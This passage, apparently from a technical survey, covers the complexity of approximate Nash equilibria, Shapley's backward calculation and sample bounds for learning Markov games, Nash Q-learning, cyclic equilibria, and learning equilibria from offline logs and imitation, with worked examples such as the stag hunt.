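Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, for some constant ε, one can hardly improve on this search. The result assumes "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that solving the hidden-path problem takes time 2ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, when the two programs have total length n. Rubinstein's result left open how the required time depends on ε. The search has log N/ε² in the exponent, but the lower bounds from earlier methods had only log N/ε, so halving ε might have doubled the required exponent instead of quadrupling it.

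Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, closed this gap in September 2026 with results generated by an OpenAI model. Let ε(N) shrink gradually to zero while staying well above 1/√N. Then for every constant c > 0, no algorithm finds an ε(N)-equilibrium of every N by N game in time

N^(((log N)/ε(N)²)^(1−c)).

The theorem assumes both ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD.

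The proof starts from a hard game among about m players, each of whom deals with only a few others, and packs it into a game between two. In the older construction, an action of either player describes the behaviour of a block of k of the m small players. The number of actions N is then about 2ᵏ, up to logarithms in the exponent. Two random blocks share only about k²/m links, so the payoffs that matter shrink to that size, and ε must be at most about k²/m. Golowich gives one player small blocks of size t and the other large ones of size m/t, so that every pair of blocks shares a constant number of links. A code keeps the number of actions for the large blocks down to about 2ᵗ, at the price of shrinking the payoffs to about t/√m. Setting ε ≈ t/√m and log N ≈ t gives

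m ≈ (log N)²/ε².

The original game takes time about 2ᵐ, which is N^(log N/ε²). The older construction gives m ≈ (log N)²/ε and hence the weaker bound.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). It concerns circuits whose gates add, subtract, scale, copy or compare numbers between 0 and 1. The wires may form loops, so the values have to be consistent with one another. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture precisely as the claim that, for some constants τ < 1/4 and γ between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates to within τ. For games, the conjecture would mean that finding strategies that nearly satisfy most players is as hard as finding strategies that satisfy all of them very precisely.

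OpenAI proved the conjecture in a paper dated 25 September 2026. The proof uses a quasilinear reduction, so the new problem is longer than the old one only by logarithmic factors. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the original conjecture requires a quasilinear reduction. A longer problem would weaken the bound on the running time. Golowich's lower bound therefore depends only on ETH for PPAD.

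The recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not contradict ETH for PPAD. ETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude each produced an algorithm that disproves it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes these algorithms as only slightly subexponential, and argues that a weaker hypothesis, which rules out time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0, remains plausible. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, which ETH for PPAD already allows.

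### What polynomial time can reach

The lower bounds for constant ε hold only when ε is below some small, unspecified threshold. Meanwhile, researchers have been lowering the error that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee in every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The three-step method with 2N − 1 queries guarantees an error of 1/2. Later algorithms lowered this to 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393, which remained the best guarantee for fifteen years until a refinement reached 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered it to about 0.30954. For any chosen δ > 0, its algorithm guarantees an error at most δ above that figure, in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/δ.

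Like its two predecessors, the algorithm first adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains, until no small change reduces it further. The resulting strategies may not form an equilibrium, so the algorithm then mixes them with others that the same calculation produces. Better analysis could not improve the two earlier algorithms' guarantees, because on some games those algorithms do exactly as badly as their guarantees allow. Li and Li therefore changed how the algorithm mixes the strategies. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

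An error of 0.31 is large. In the stag hunt, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, each hunter could still gain up to 1.24 by deviating. If both hunters toss fair coins, each could gain only 0.5 by deviating, so tossing coins already meets the guarantee.

More players make the problem harder. For k players, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for ten players, and the errors guaranteed by known improvements also approach 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues show that polynomial-time algorithms cannot avoid this if ETH for PPAD holds. Under that assumption, for every fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, even when every payoff is 0 or 1. For ε = 0.99 that number must exceed 100, because the 1 − 1/k algorithm achieves that error for up to 100 players.

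In this construction, each player of the new game submits a sequence of action combinations from the original game, and these pass through several rounds of filtering. Only a sequence that survives every round at full weight earns 1, so the average payoff is close to zero. If the players' mixed strategies do not reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, some sequence survives almost surely, and any player could earn nearly 1 by switching to it. So if no player can gain more than 0.99 by switching, the mixed strategies must reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

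## Games played over many states

In a football match or a price war, each move changes the situation in which the players make the next one. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced a model for this that game theorists call a stochastic game and computer scientists call a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state s. The players choose actions a and b at the same time, receive payoffs that depend on s, a and b, and move to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). The game either ends after a horizon of H steps or never ends, in which case the players multiply a payoff t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1.

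A policy is a player's plan for the whole game. A Markov policy chooses a mixed strategy based only on the current state and step number, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. Other policies may also depend on what happened earlier.

### Shapley's backward calculation

Take a zero-sum game with H steps. Nothing follows the last step, so each state there is an ordinary matrix game with a value. One step earlier, we can add the expected value of the next state to each payoff and solve the resulting matrix game. Repeating this back to the first step gives

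Qₕ(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

Vₕ(s) = the value of the matrix game with payoffs Qₕ(s, a, b),

where r is the row player's payoff and V is zero after the last step. The numbers Q are the action values.

The minimax theorem lets a single number, V(s′), summarize play from s′ onward. The players may have several optimal strategies there, but every combination of them gives the row player V(s′), so we don't need to know in advance which ones they will use.

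If the game never ends, there is no last step to start from. Shapley's solution was to apply the same calculation repeatedly to any starting list of numbers V(s):

(TV)(s) = the value of the matrix game with payoffs r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

Suppose two lists V and W differ by at most d in every state. Their matrices then differ by at most γd in every entry, because each entry includes γ times an average of the next states' numbers. The value of a matrix game changes by at most the largest change in a payoff, so TV and TW also differ by at most γd. This makes T a contraction, so applying it repeatedly to any starting list converges to the same list V\*, which contains the value of the game from each state.

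For example, let two players repeat Pursue–Evade until both choose Left, with γ = 1/2. If v is the value of the game, the matrix for one round is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | v/2 |
| **Right** | v/2 | 2 + v/2 |

Starting from v = 0, the calculation gives 0.667, 0.833, 0.868 and 0.875, and converges to 5 − √17 ≈ 0.877. At equilibrium each player chooses Left with probability 0.78, compared with 2/3 when they play only once.

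### How errors add up over the steps

A learner who knows neither the payoffs nor the transitions can also work backwards. At the last step, it samples every pair of actions in every state, averages the payoffs and solves the resulting games. At the step before, it draws new samples and adds to each sampled payoff the estimated value of the state that came next. Suppose each average is within ε of its expectation. Then

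error in Vₕ ≤ ε + error in Vₕ₊₁,

so the estimated value of the whole game is off by at most Hε. The same argument shows that the row player's estimated policy guarantees at least the estimated value minus Hε, and therefore at least the true value minus 2Hε. In the discounted game, each further step multiplies earlier errors by γ, so the value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99.

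Suppose a game has 10 steps, 20 states and 10 actions per player, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. The learner must estimate 20,000 averages. To get a policy within 0.5 of the value, which can be as high as 10, each average must be within 0.025 of its expectation. The sampled totals can also be as high as 10, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a sample size of about 1.09 million per average, or 22 billion in all.

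This count grows like H⁵SAB/ε², where S is the number of states, A and B are now the numbers of actions for the two players rather than payoff matrices, and ε is now the error in the whole game. A more careful analysis reduces the count by a factor of H. The total payoff lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, and the variances from the separate steps add up to at most that. The average variance per step is therefore at most H/4, whereas the Hoeffding calculation allows for H²/4 at every step.

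### Sample bounds for zero-sum Markov games

The number of samples needed also depends on how the learner may collect them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation*. With a generative model, the learner can simulate any actions in any state. With local access, it can return only to states it has already visited. With online access, it must play from the start each time, so it can reach rare states only through play. One sample is one step of play, so an episode of H steps gives H samples. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

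In *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) prove an upper sample bound of SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) for the plug-in method with a generative model in discounted games. The factor AB is unavoidable if the learner finds out the payoffs only after sampling, because those payoffs could make any transition important. If the learner knows the payoffs while sampling, their lower bound has A + B in place of AB.

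Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, closed the same gap for online play. Earlier algorithms needed a number of samples proportional to S²AB. The paper's first algorithm, an optimistic form of Q-learning, reduced this to SAB, and its second, Nash V-learning, reduced it to S(A + B), which no algorithm can improve. In V-learning, each player runs a no-regret rule over their own actions in each state and stores one value for the state rather than one for every pair of actions, which avoids the product AB. The simulated players in the query algorithm for one-step games similarly needed about N payoffs instead of N².

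However, the sample bound for Nash V-learning grows faster with the horizon. The version with the best bound takes H⁶S(A + B)/ε² samples, whereas an algorithm in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) takes H⁴SAB/ε². When both players have the same number of actions, V-learning has the smaller bound only if that number exceeds 2H², which is 200 actions in a ten-step game.

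*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent algorithm that also takes H⁴SAB/ε² samples but needs less memory. Both H⁴ bounds hold only after a minimum number of samples, S³ABH⁴ for the older algorithm and SABH¹⁰ for the newer one, so the first applies when ε is at most 1/S and the second when ε is at most 1/H³. In the example with 20 states and 10 steps, these limits are 0.05 and 0.001, so neither bound covers a target of 0.5. The newer algorithm's condition is easier to meet when S > H³. Li, Jiao and colleagues give the example of Go, with 2³⁶¹ states, but both algorithms need samples in proportion to the number of states, and no learner could collect that many.

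With a generative model, the worst-case rate is known up to logarithmic factors. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, find an ε-equilibrium from H⁴S(A + B)/ε² samples for every ε between 0 and H, and prove that no algorithm can do better. Their learner chooses its samples according to the players' current strategies instead of sampling all pairs of actions equally often. For online play, the comparison by Li, Jiao and colleagues includes no algorithm whose bound has both H⁴ and A + B.

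### When the second step has two equilibria

In a general-sum game, the backward calculation can get stuck at the first state it reaches. Suppose two hunters will play the stag hunt in the afternoon if they can reach the forest. In the morning, each can either rest or give up 1.75 in payoff to clear the path. Each hunter who clears it raises the chance of reaching the forest by 1/2, and if they don't reach it, they get no further payoff.

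In the afternoon, the hunters get 4 each if they hunt stag and 3 each if they hunt hare. The table adds the afternoon's expected payoff to the morning's costs.

| Morning | If they would hunt stag | If they would hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| Both clear the path | 2.25, 2.25 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Only the first hunter clears it | 0.25, 2 | −0.25, 1.5 |
| Neither clears it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Clearing the path adds half the afternoon's payoff to a hunter's total and subtracts 1.75. Whatever the other hunter does in the morning, this is a gain of 0.25 if they would hunt stag in the afternoon and a loss of 0.25 if they would hunt hare. So if they would hunt stag, both clear the path and get 2.25 each, and if they would hunt hare, neither clears it and both get 0. The two afternoon equilibria differ by only 1 in each hunter's payoff, but because they lead to different choices in the morning, the difference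 over the day is 2.25.

Policies that depend on the past add equilibria. For example, the hunters might hunt stag if only the first hunter cleared the path, and hare if both did. The first hunter then gets 0.25 for clearing and 0 for resting. The second gets 2 for resting but only 1.25 for helping, because they would then hunt hare. So the first hunter doing all the clearing is an equilibrium.

A learner can still choose an equilibrium in every state, working backwards from the last step. If its estimates are accurate enough, the result is an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, because the containment theorem applies to entire policies as well as to single actions. But the payoffs at earlier steps depend on the equilibria chosen at later ones, so a selection rule that switches equilibria after a tiny payoff error can change behaviour at every earlier step.

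### Nash Q-learning

In Q-learning, a learner keeps an estimate of every action value and corrects it after each step of play. With two players, player i's correction is

Qᵢ(s, a, b) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a, b) + α[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)],

where α is a step size and Vᵢ(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The methods differ in how they compute Vᵢ. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, review several of them. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, uses the value of the matrix game in s′, as Shapley's calculation does, and converges to the correct action values in every zero-sum game. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash Q-learning, from 1998, instead uses the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, so it also applies to general-sum games.

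The proof that Nash Q-learning converges needs one of two conditions to hold for every estimated game that arises during learning:

- the game has a global optimum, an outcome that gives every player their highest payoff in the game, and the updates use it;
- the game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player loses if the others deviate, and the updates use it.

Each condition gives the players a single payoff to pass back. This is obvious for global optima. If σ and τ are two saddle points, then

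u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(τ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(τ₁, τ₂),

because σ₁ is a best response to σ₂, and player 1 does not lose at τ when player 2 deviates to σ₂. Swapping σ and τ gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal. This is almost the argument that gave zero-sum games one value.

In the hunters' game, both conditions hold at the final action values, but they lead to different play. Hunting stag is a global optimum of the afternoon game, and if the hunters will hunt stag, clearing the path is a global optimum of the morning game. Hunting hare is a saddle point of the afternoon game, since a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and if the hunters will hunt hare, resting is a saddle point of the morning game. A learner that uses global optima ends with 2.25 for each hunter, and one that uses saddle points ends with 0 for each.

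Shoham and colleagues object that a game is very unlikely to meet the conditions at every intermediate stage, and that it is hard to check beforehand whether it will. They add that when a game has several optimal equilibria, the players need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and it is then unclear why they should use learning to coordinate. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to a lemma in the original proof and proposes stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

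Nash Q-learning can converge even when the conditions that guarantee convergence are violated. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested it on two small games where agents move around a grid, and the estimated games violated the conditions in both. The method always converged in the first grid, where all equilibria have the same action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three different sets of equilibrium action values. In both grids, agents that used the method were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than agents that ignored each other's actions.

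### Action values can leave the equilibrium open

Even the correct action values may not be enough to find an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) prove this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, using games in which only one player acts at a time. In their example, player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 acts in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or move it to the other one. The discount factor γ is 3/4. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

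| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 (player 1 acts)** | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **State 2 (player 2 acts)** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has no stationary equilibrium without randomising. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so player 2 also prefers to keep, and player 1 then prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

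At this equilibrium, player 1's action values in state 1 are 4 for both keeping and sending, and player 2's action values in state 2 are also both 4. Each player is therefore indifferent between the two actions, and any mixture is consistent with these values. Finding the mixture that also makes the other player indifferent requires information that the action values do not contain.

Suppose we raise four of the eight payoffs by 0.25. Player 1 now gets 0.25 more when player 1 sends from state 1 and when player 2 keeps in state 2, and player 2 gets 0.25 more when player 1 keeps in state 1 and when player 2 sends from state 2. Every action value stays the same, but in the new game's only stationary equilibrium, both players send with probability 1/2. A learner therefore cannot tell from the action values which of the two games it is in, even if it knows them all exactly. Zinkevich and colleagues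 note that storing the values of the states as well might solve the problem.

This problem cannot arise in zero-sum games. If one player acts and is indifferent between two actions, the opponent is indifferent too, so how the player mixes them changes neither player's value. When both players act at once, they can use any optimal strategies for the matrix of action values.

In the keep-or-send game, calculating backward from a last step never settles on one policy. After the first few steps, the players' best choices repeat every five steps: both keep, both keep, only player 1 sends, both send, only player 2 sends. This pattern is an equilibrium if both players keep track of the step number, and Zinkevich and colleagues call it a cyclic equilibrium. In their experiments on random games with simultaneous moves, value iteration found a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time. In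 26% of the largest games, none of the methods they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium.

### Samples for general-sum Markov games

A Markov game with one state and one step is an ordinary game, so the lower bound for Nash equilibria that is exponential in the number of players still applies. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) therefore extends V-learning to correlated equilibria. With S states, H steps per episode and Aᵢ actions for player i, the algorithm finds an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium online in H⁵S maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε² episodes, or H⁶S maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but maxᵢ Aᵢ is only 10.

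Song and colleagues also find Nash equilibria efficiently in Markov potential games. In these games, when one player changes policy alone, a single function of all the policies changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Ignoring factors that depend on the horizon and the size of that function, this takes S ΣAᵢ/ε³ episodes. The method returns only one equilibrium, though there may be several. For example, the stag hunt is a potential game, and players who improve their policies one at a time can get stuck hunting hare.

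The table lists the bounds on the number of samples. The first row follows from the fourth because a CCE of a two-player zero-sum game gives a Nash equilibrium.

| Target | Access | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, two-player zero-sum | Generative | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | Li, Chi and colleagues |
| Nash, two-player zero-sum | Online | H⁴SAB/ε² | Li, Jiao and colleagues |
| Nash, two-player zero-sum | Online | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | Li, Jiao and colleagues, for V-learning |
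| CCE, general-sum | Generative | H⁴S ΣAᵢ/ε² | Li, Chi and colleagues |
| CCE, general-sum | Online | H⁶S maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε² | Song and colleagues |
| CE, general-sum | Online | H⁷S maxᵢ Aᵢ²/ε² | Song and colleagues |
| Nash, general-sum | Any | Exponential in m | Song and colleagues |

All of these bounds except the last grow in proportion to S, which rules out games with very many states unless the states share some structure. Fan and colleagues assume that each player's action values are linear in d known features of the state and the player's own action. With local access, they find an ε-CCE from about m²d²H⁶ log S/ε² samples when the number of states is not too large. For 2³⁶¹ states, log S is only 250, but the bound helps only if features that fit the game are available.

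### What coarse correlation does not fix

The online algorithms for CCE in the table return policies that are awkward to use. To play a V-learning policy, which is a mixture over the history of learning, the players must draw a common random position in that history and follow what they did there. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, give an online algorithm that returns a Markov CCE, which depends only on the state and the step number. It needs more episodes, about H¹⁰S³ maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε³.

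The main result of Daskalakis and colleagues is that finding an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard in discounted games that never end, even with two players who take turns, γ = 1/2 and a constant error. In a one-step game, by contrast, a CCE can be found by solving a linear program. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions for a signal to coordinate, so every CCE is a Nash equilibrium. The problem is then to find a stationary Nash equilibrium, as in the keep-or-send game. Their proof builds a game in which the probability of choosing one of two actions in each state represents a number in a circuit, and any approximate equilibrium gives numbers that nearly satisfy every gate.

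The difficulty comes from requiring a stationary policy. If the policy may change with the step number, one can cut the game off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is 19 steps for γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.01, and solve a linear program in each state, working backwards from the last step. A stationary policy has no last step to start from, so the next-state values in each program's payoffs depend on the policy that the program is supposed to find. In a zero-sum game, Shapley's contraction resolves this circularity, because the value does not depend on which solution the players choose.

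*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that hardness does not require games in which correlation is useless, a question the first proof left open. The problem remains PPAD-complete when both players act and affect payoffs but only one controls which state comes next, even with two actions each and a fixed discount factor. For equilibria in which no player can gain by deviating from any starting state, this holds at constant accuracy without any extra conjecture. For equilibria that must hold only from the game's given starting point, both papers assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture to prove hardness at constant accuracy. Without it, they prove hardness only when the allowed error shrinks as the game grows.

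Players who learn without any shared signal face a further obstacle. In a repeated one-step game, low regret for every player is enough for a CCE. In a Markov game, deviating also changes which states a player reaches, in a way that depends on the other players' changing policies. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) analyses players who see only their own feedback. If each player learns the exact value of each of their actions after every episode, the error after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). With H = 10 steps per episode, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

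Discounting reduces this to a quasi-polynomial number of episodes, because the players can ignore the distant future. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, if ETH for PPAD holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach every inverse-polynomial accuracy when the CCE must be a mixture of polynomially many profiles of independent policies. Such learners produce mixtures of this kind.

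## Learning from fixed records of play

V-learning and the other methods for Markov games gather new data as they learn. An analyst who has only a log of past auctions or poker hands cannot, and if the log never shows what follows some action, no algorithm can find out. This is less of a problem for a single decision-maker, whose log needs to cover only the states and actions that one optimal policy would visit, because the learner can assume the worst about everything else. Cui and Du, in *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* (2022), prove that the log must cover more than this in a game, even a zero-sum one.

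### One missing cell

Their proof uses two zero-sum games that differ only in the bottom-left payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If that payoff is 0, the only equilibrium is Top–Left. If it is 1, the only equilibrium is Bottom–Right. Even if the log contains each of the other three cells thousands of times, including the equilibrium cells of both games, the learner cannot tell which game it is in. If both players choose each action with probability 1/2, the duality gap is 0.25 in either game, and no pair of strategies has a smaller gap in both.

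The missing cell matters because one player could reach it by deviating alone from either equilibrium. If the log of the first game lacked Bottom–Right instead, the learner could still confirm that Top–Left is an equilibrium, because neither player can reach Bottom–Right by deviating alone from Top–Left.

Cui and Du's condition, unilateral coverage, requires that for some equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the log covers every cell that can come up when one player plays the equilibrium and the other plays any action. No weaker coverage condition is enough, because learning can fail if even one such deviation is missing. In a 10 by 10 game, the log must cover 19 cells (one row and one column) if the equilibrium is pure, and all 100 if both players mix over all ten actions.

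### Assuming the worst

Under this condition, a cautious version of the plug-in method works. In a one-step game, the learner builds two payoff tables. The low table L holds each cell's average payoff in the log minus a margin for sampling error, or the lowest possible payoff if the log has no data for that cell. The high table U holds the average plus the margin, or the highest possible payoff if there is no data. The row player uses a strategy x̂ that is optimal in L, and the column player uses a strategy ŷ that is optimal in U.

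With high probability, no entry of L exceeds the true payoff. Therefore, for every column strategy y,

x̂ᵀAy ≥ x̂ᵀLy ≥ value of L ≥ minⱼ (x\*ᵀL)ⱼ ≥ v − 2w,

where w is the largest margin in the rows that x\* uses. Gaps elsewhere in the log do no harm. The same argument for U involves only the columns that y\* uses, and these rows and columns together are the cells in Cui and Du's condition. The true value lies between the values of L and U, so the learner can also see how good its answer is. In the example with a missing cell, the two values are 0.25 and 0.75, and no amount of data on the other cells brings them closer together.

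In the earlier 10 by 10 example, 1,659 samples per cell gave a strategy within 0.1 of the value. If the log evenly covers only the 19 cells in the row and column of a pure equilibrium, about 31,500 records give the same guarantee, compared with 166,000 for the whole table. But logs of good play are rarely so even. If the players choose the equilibrium cell 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 18 cells, the learner needs about 3 million records.

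For a Markov game with H steps, the algorithm works backwards:

1. Split the log into H parts and use one part for each step, which keeps the errors at different steps independent.
2. In each state, build a low and a high table from the average payoffs plus the expected low or high value of the next state. The margin is about 4H√(ln(HSAB/δ)/n) for a pair of actions that the log contains n times in that state.
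3. Solve both matrix games and pass their values back to the step before.
4. Return the row player's strategies from the low tables and the column player's from the high tables.

The number of records needed depends on a coefficient C\*, defined by Cui and Du. It is the largest ratio between how often a state and pair of actions would occur under a one-sided deviation from equilibrium and how often they appear in the log. For the lopsided log above, C\* is 1,800. A refined version of the algorithm, with margins based on the variance of the next state's value, finds an ε-equilibrium from about C\*SABH³/ε² recorded games.

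In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) reduced the factor AB to A + B. For discounted games, their bound is CS(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²) recorded steps, where C is a slightly smaller version of C\*. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their method is also simpler. It uses the whole log at once and repeats the cautious calculation until it converges, which it does because Shapley's calculation is still a contraction after the margins are subtracted.

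### Logs of general-sum games

In a general-sum game, a strategy that is safe against every opponent need not be part of any equilibrium, so solving a low and a high table separately no longer works. Cui and Du, in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), instead score each complete strategy profile by

Σᵢ [highest plausible payoff from i's best deviation − lowest plausible payoff to i in the profile]

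and return the profile with the lowest score. The score is an upper limit on the players' total gain from deviating, so a low score certifies an approximate equilibrium.

Suppose a log of the stag hunt covers every cell except the one where both hunt stag, and the learner knows only that payoffs there lie between 0 and 4. Hunting hare together has a score of about 0, since each hunter gets 3 and would get only 0 by switching. Hunting stag together has a score of 8, because each hunter's payoff could be anything from 0 to 4. The method therefore returns the hare equilibrium, although the stag equilibrium is better for both. If the log covers all four cells well, both equilibria have scores near zero, and sampling error can determine which one the method returns.

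Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs about m²H⁴S²C ΣAᵢ/ε² recorded games for m players, where C measures how well the log covers the best-covered equilibrium and its one-sided deviations. The bound depends on the sum of the players' action counts because Cui and Du put the margin on the payoff of a whole strategy profile, where errors in different cells partly cancel. When two players mix evenly over ten actions each, the average of 100 equally uncertain cells has a tenth of the error of one cell. The margin must hold for every strategy at once, which reduces this gain, but the dependence on the action counts still falls from AB to A + B. The same idea improved their bound for zero-sum games.

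This result is consistent with the lower bound that is exponential in the number of players, because a log with good coverage contains information about where an equilibrium is. With ten players and ten actions each, a pure equilibrium and its one-sided deviations cover only 91 of the ten billion action combinations. If all ten players mix over all their actions, the equilibrium and its deviations cover every combination, and the theorem applies only to logs of more than 80 billion games. Finding the profile with the lowest score can also require trying every profile, which fits the hardness of computing Nash equilibria.

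In large games, no realistic log of play covers any equilibrium together with all deviations from it. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the task as equilibrium selection. Among strategies that seem to have a low Nash gap, its method prefers those whose gap can be estimated more reliably from the log.

### Adding structure to the game

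Some recent methods need no pessimism because they change the game. They subtract from each player's payoff η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the player's strategy is from a given reference strategy. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the penalised zero-sum game, and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games with several steps. For general-sum games, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) gives an error that shrinks like 1/n with n records, instead of 1/√n. As with the earlier penalty on uneven strategies, a payoff error of size d moves the solution by an amount proportional to d, which lowers a player's payoff by only about d².

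The faster rate applies to the penalised game. If the reference strategy is uniform over ten actions, a player at the penalised equilibrium could still gain up to η ln 10 by changing strategy in the original game, or 0.115 when η = 0.05, however long the log is. The zero-sum result still requires the log to cover all one-sided deviations.

Knowing the form of the payoffs can fill gaps in a log. In the example with a missing cell, if the learner knew that each payoff was a row term plus a column term, the three recorded cells would determine the fourth: 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5. The equilibrium would then be Bottom–Left, the cell missing from the log. Linear Markov games generalise this by making payoffs and transitions linear in known features, so a log has to cover the relevant combinations of features instead of every cell.

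*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies this to logs in which people compare outcomes instead of reporting payoffs. With n players, m records and a fraction ε of them corrupted, its algorithm achieves a Nash gap of order nε + n/√m if the log covers all policies. More data reduces only the second term. For less complete logs, its results again require the log to cover an equilibrium and all one-sided deviations from it.

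### Matching behaviour without matching incentives

A log that contains only actions has no payoffs to average. The learner can infer payoffs from the behaviour or copy the recorded players, whom this literature calls the experts. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to judge a copy, using the example of a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by copying an earlier version. The value gap is the most that any driver loses, compared with the earlier version, if everyone follows the recommendations. The regret gap is the largest gain that any driver can get by ignoring the new recommendations, minus the largest gain from ignoring the old ones.

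Write J(L) for a driver's payoff under the learner's recommendations, J(E) for the payoff under the expert's, and J(L, φ) and J(E, φ) for the payoffs when this driver alone deviates by following the rule φ. Then

J(L, φ) − J(L) = [J(L, φ) − J(E, φ)] + [J(E, φ) − J(E)] + [J(E) − J(L)].

The last bracket is small if the value gap is small, and the middle one depends only on the expert. The first bracket compares what the learner and the expert would recommend to the other drivers after the driver has deviated. If the log only covers drivers who followed their recommendations, it may contain no data on what would be recommended after a deviation.

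Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the expert does, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the number of steps H. The following zero-sum game with three states works the same way. In the first round, the column player chooses Stay or Leave. After Stay, the payoff is 0 in every remaining round. After Leave, the players use this table in every remaining round, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the experts know and the learner does not.

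| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 − p | −(1 − p) |
| **Bottom** | −p | p |

The expert row player would choose Top with probability p, which earns 0 on average against either column. The column player therefore gains nothing by leaving, and always choosing Stay is part of an equilibrium. A log of play at that equilibrium contains no data about the table. If the learner chooses Top with probability p̂ instead, the column player can win |p̂ − p| per round by leaving. For any p̂, some p is at least 1/2 away, so in a ten-round game the column player may be able to gain 4.5. As long as the column player stays, though, the learner's play looks the same as the expert's.

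Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. If the experts visit every state with some minimum probability, the learner can give more weight to the records that matter most when players deviate. If the experts are still available, the learner can ask them what they would do in the states that deviations lead to.

### How far copying works

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many records copying needs in a two-player zero-sum Markov game. The learner plays each action as often as the expert did in that state, and plays uniformly at random in states that the log lacks. With N recorded games, the duality gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

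C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(SA ln²(2S/δ)/N),

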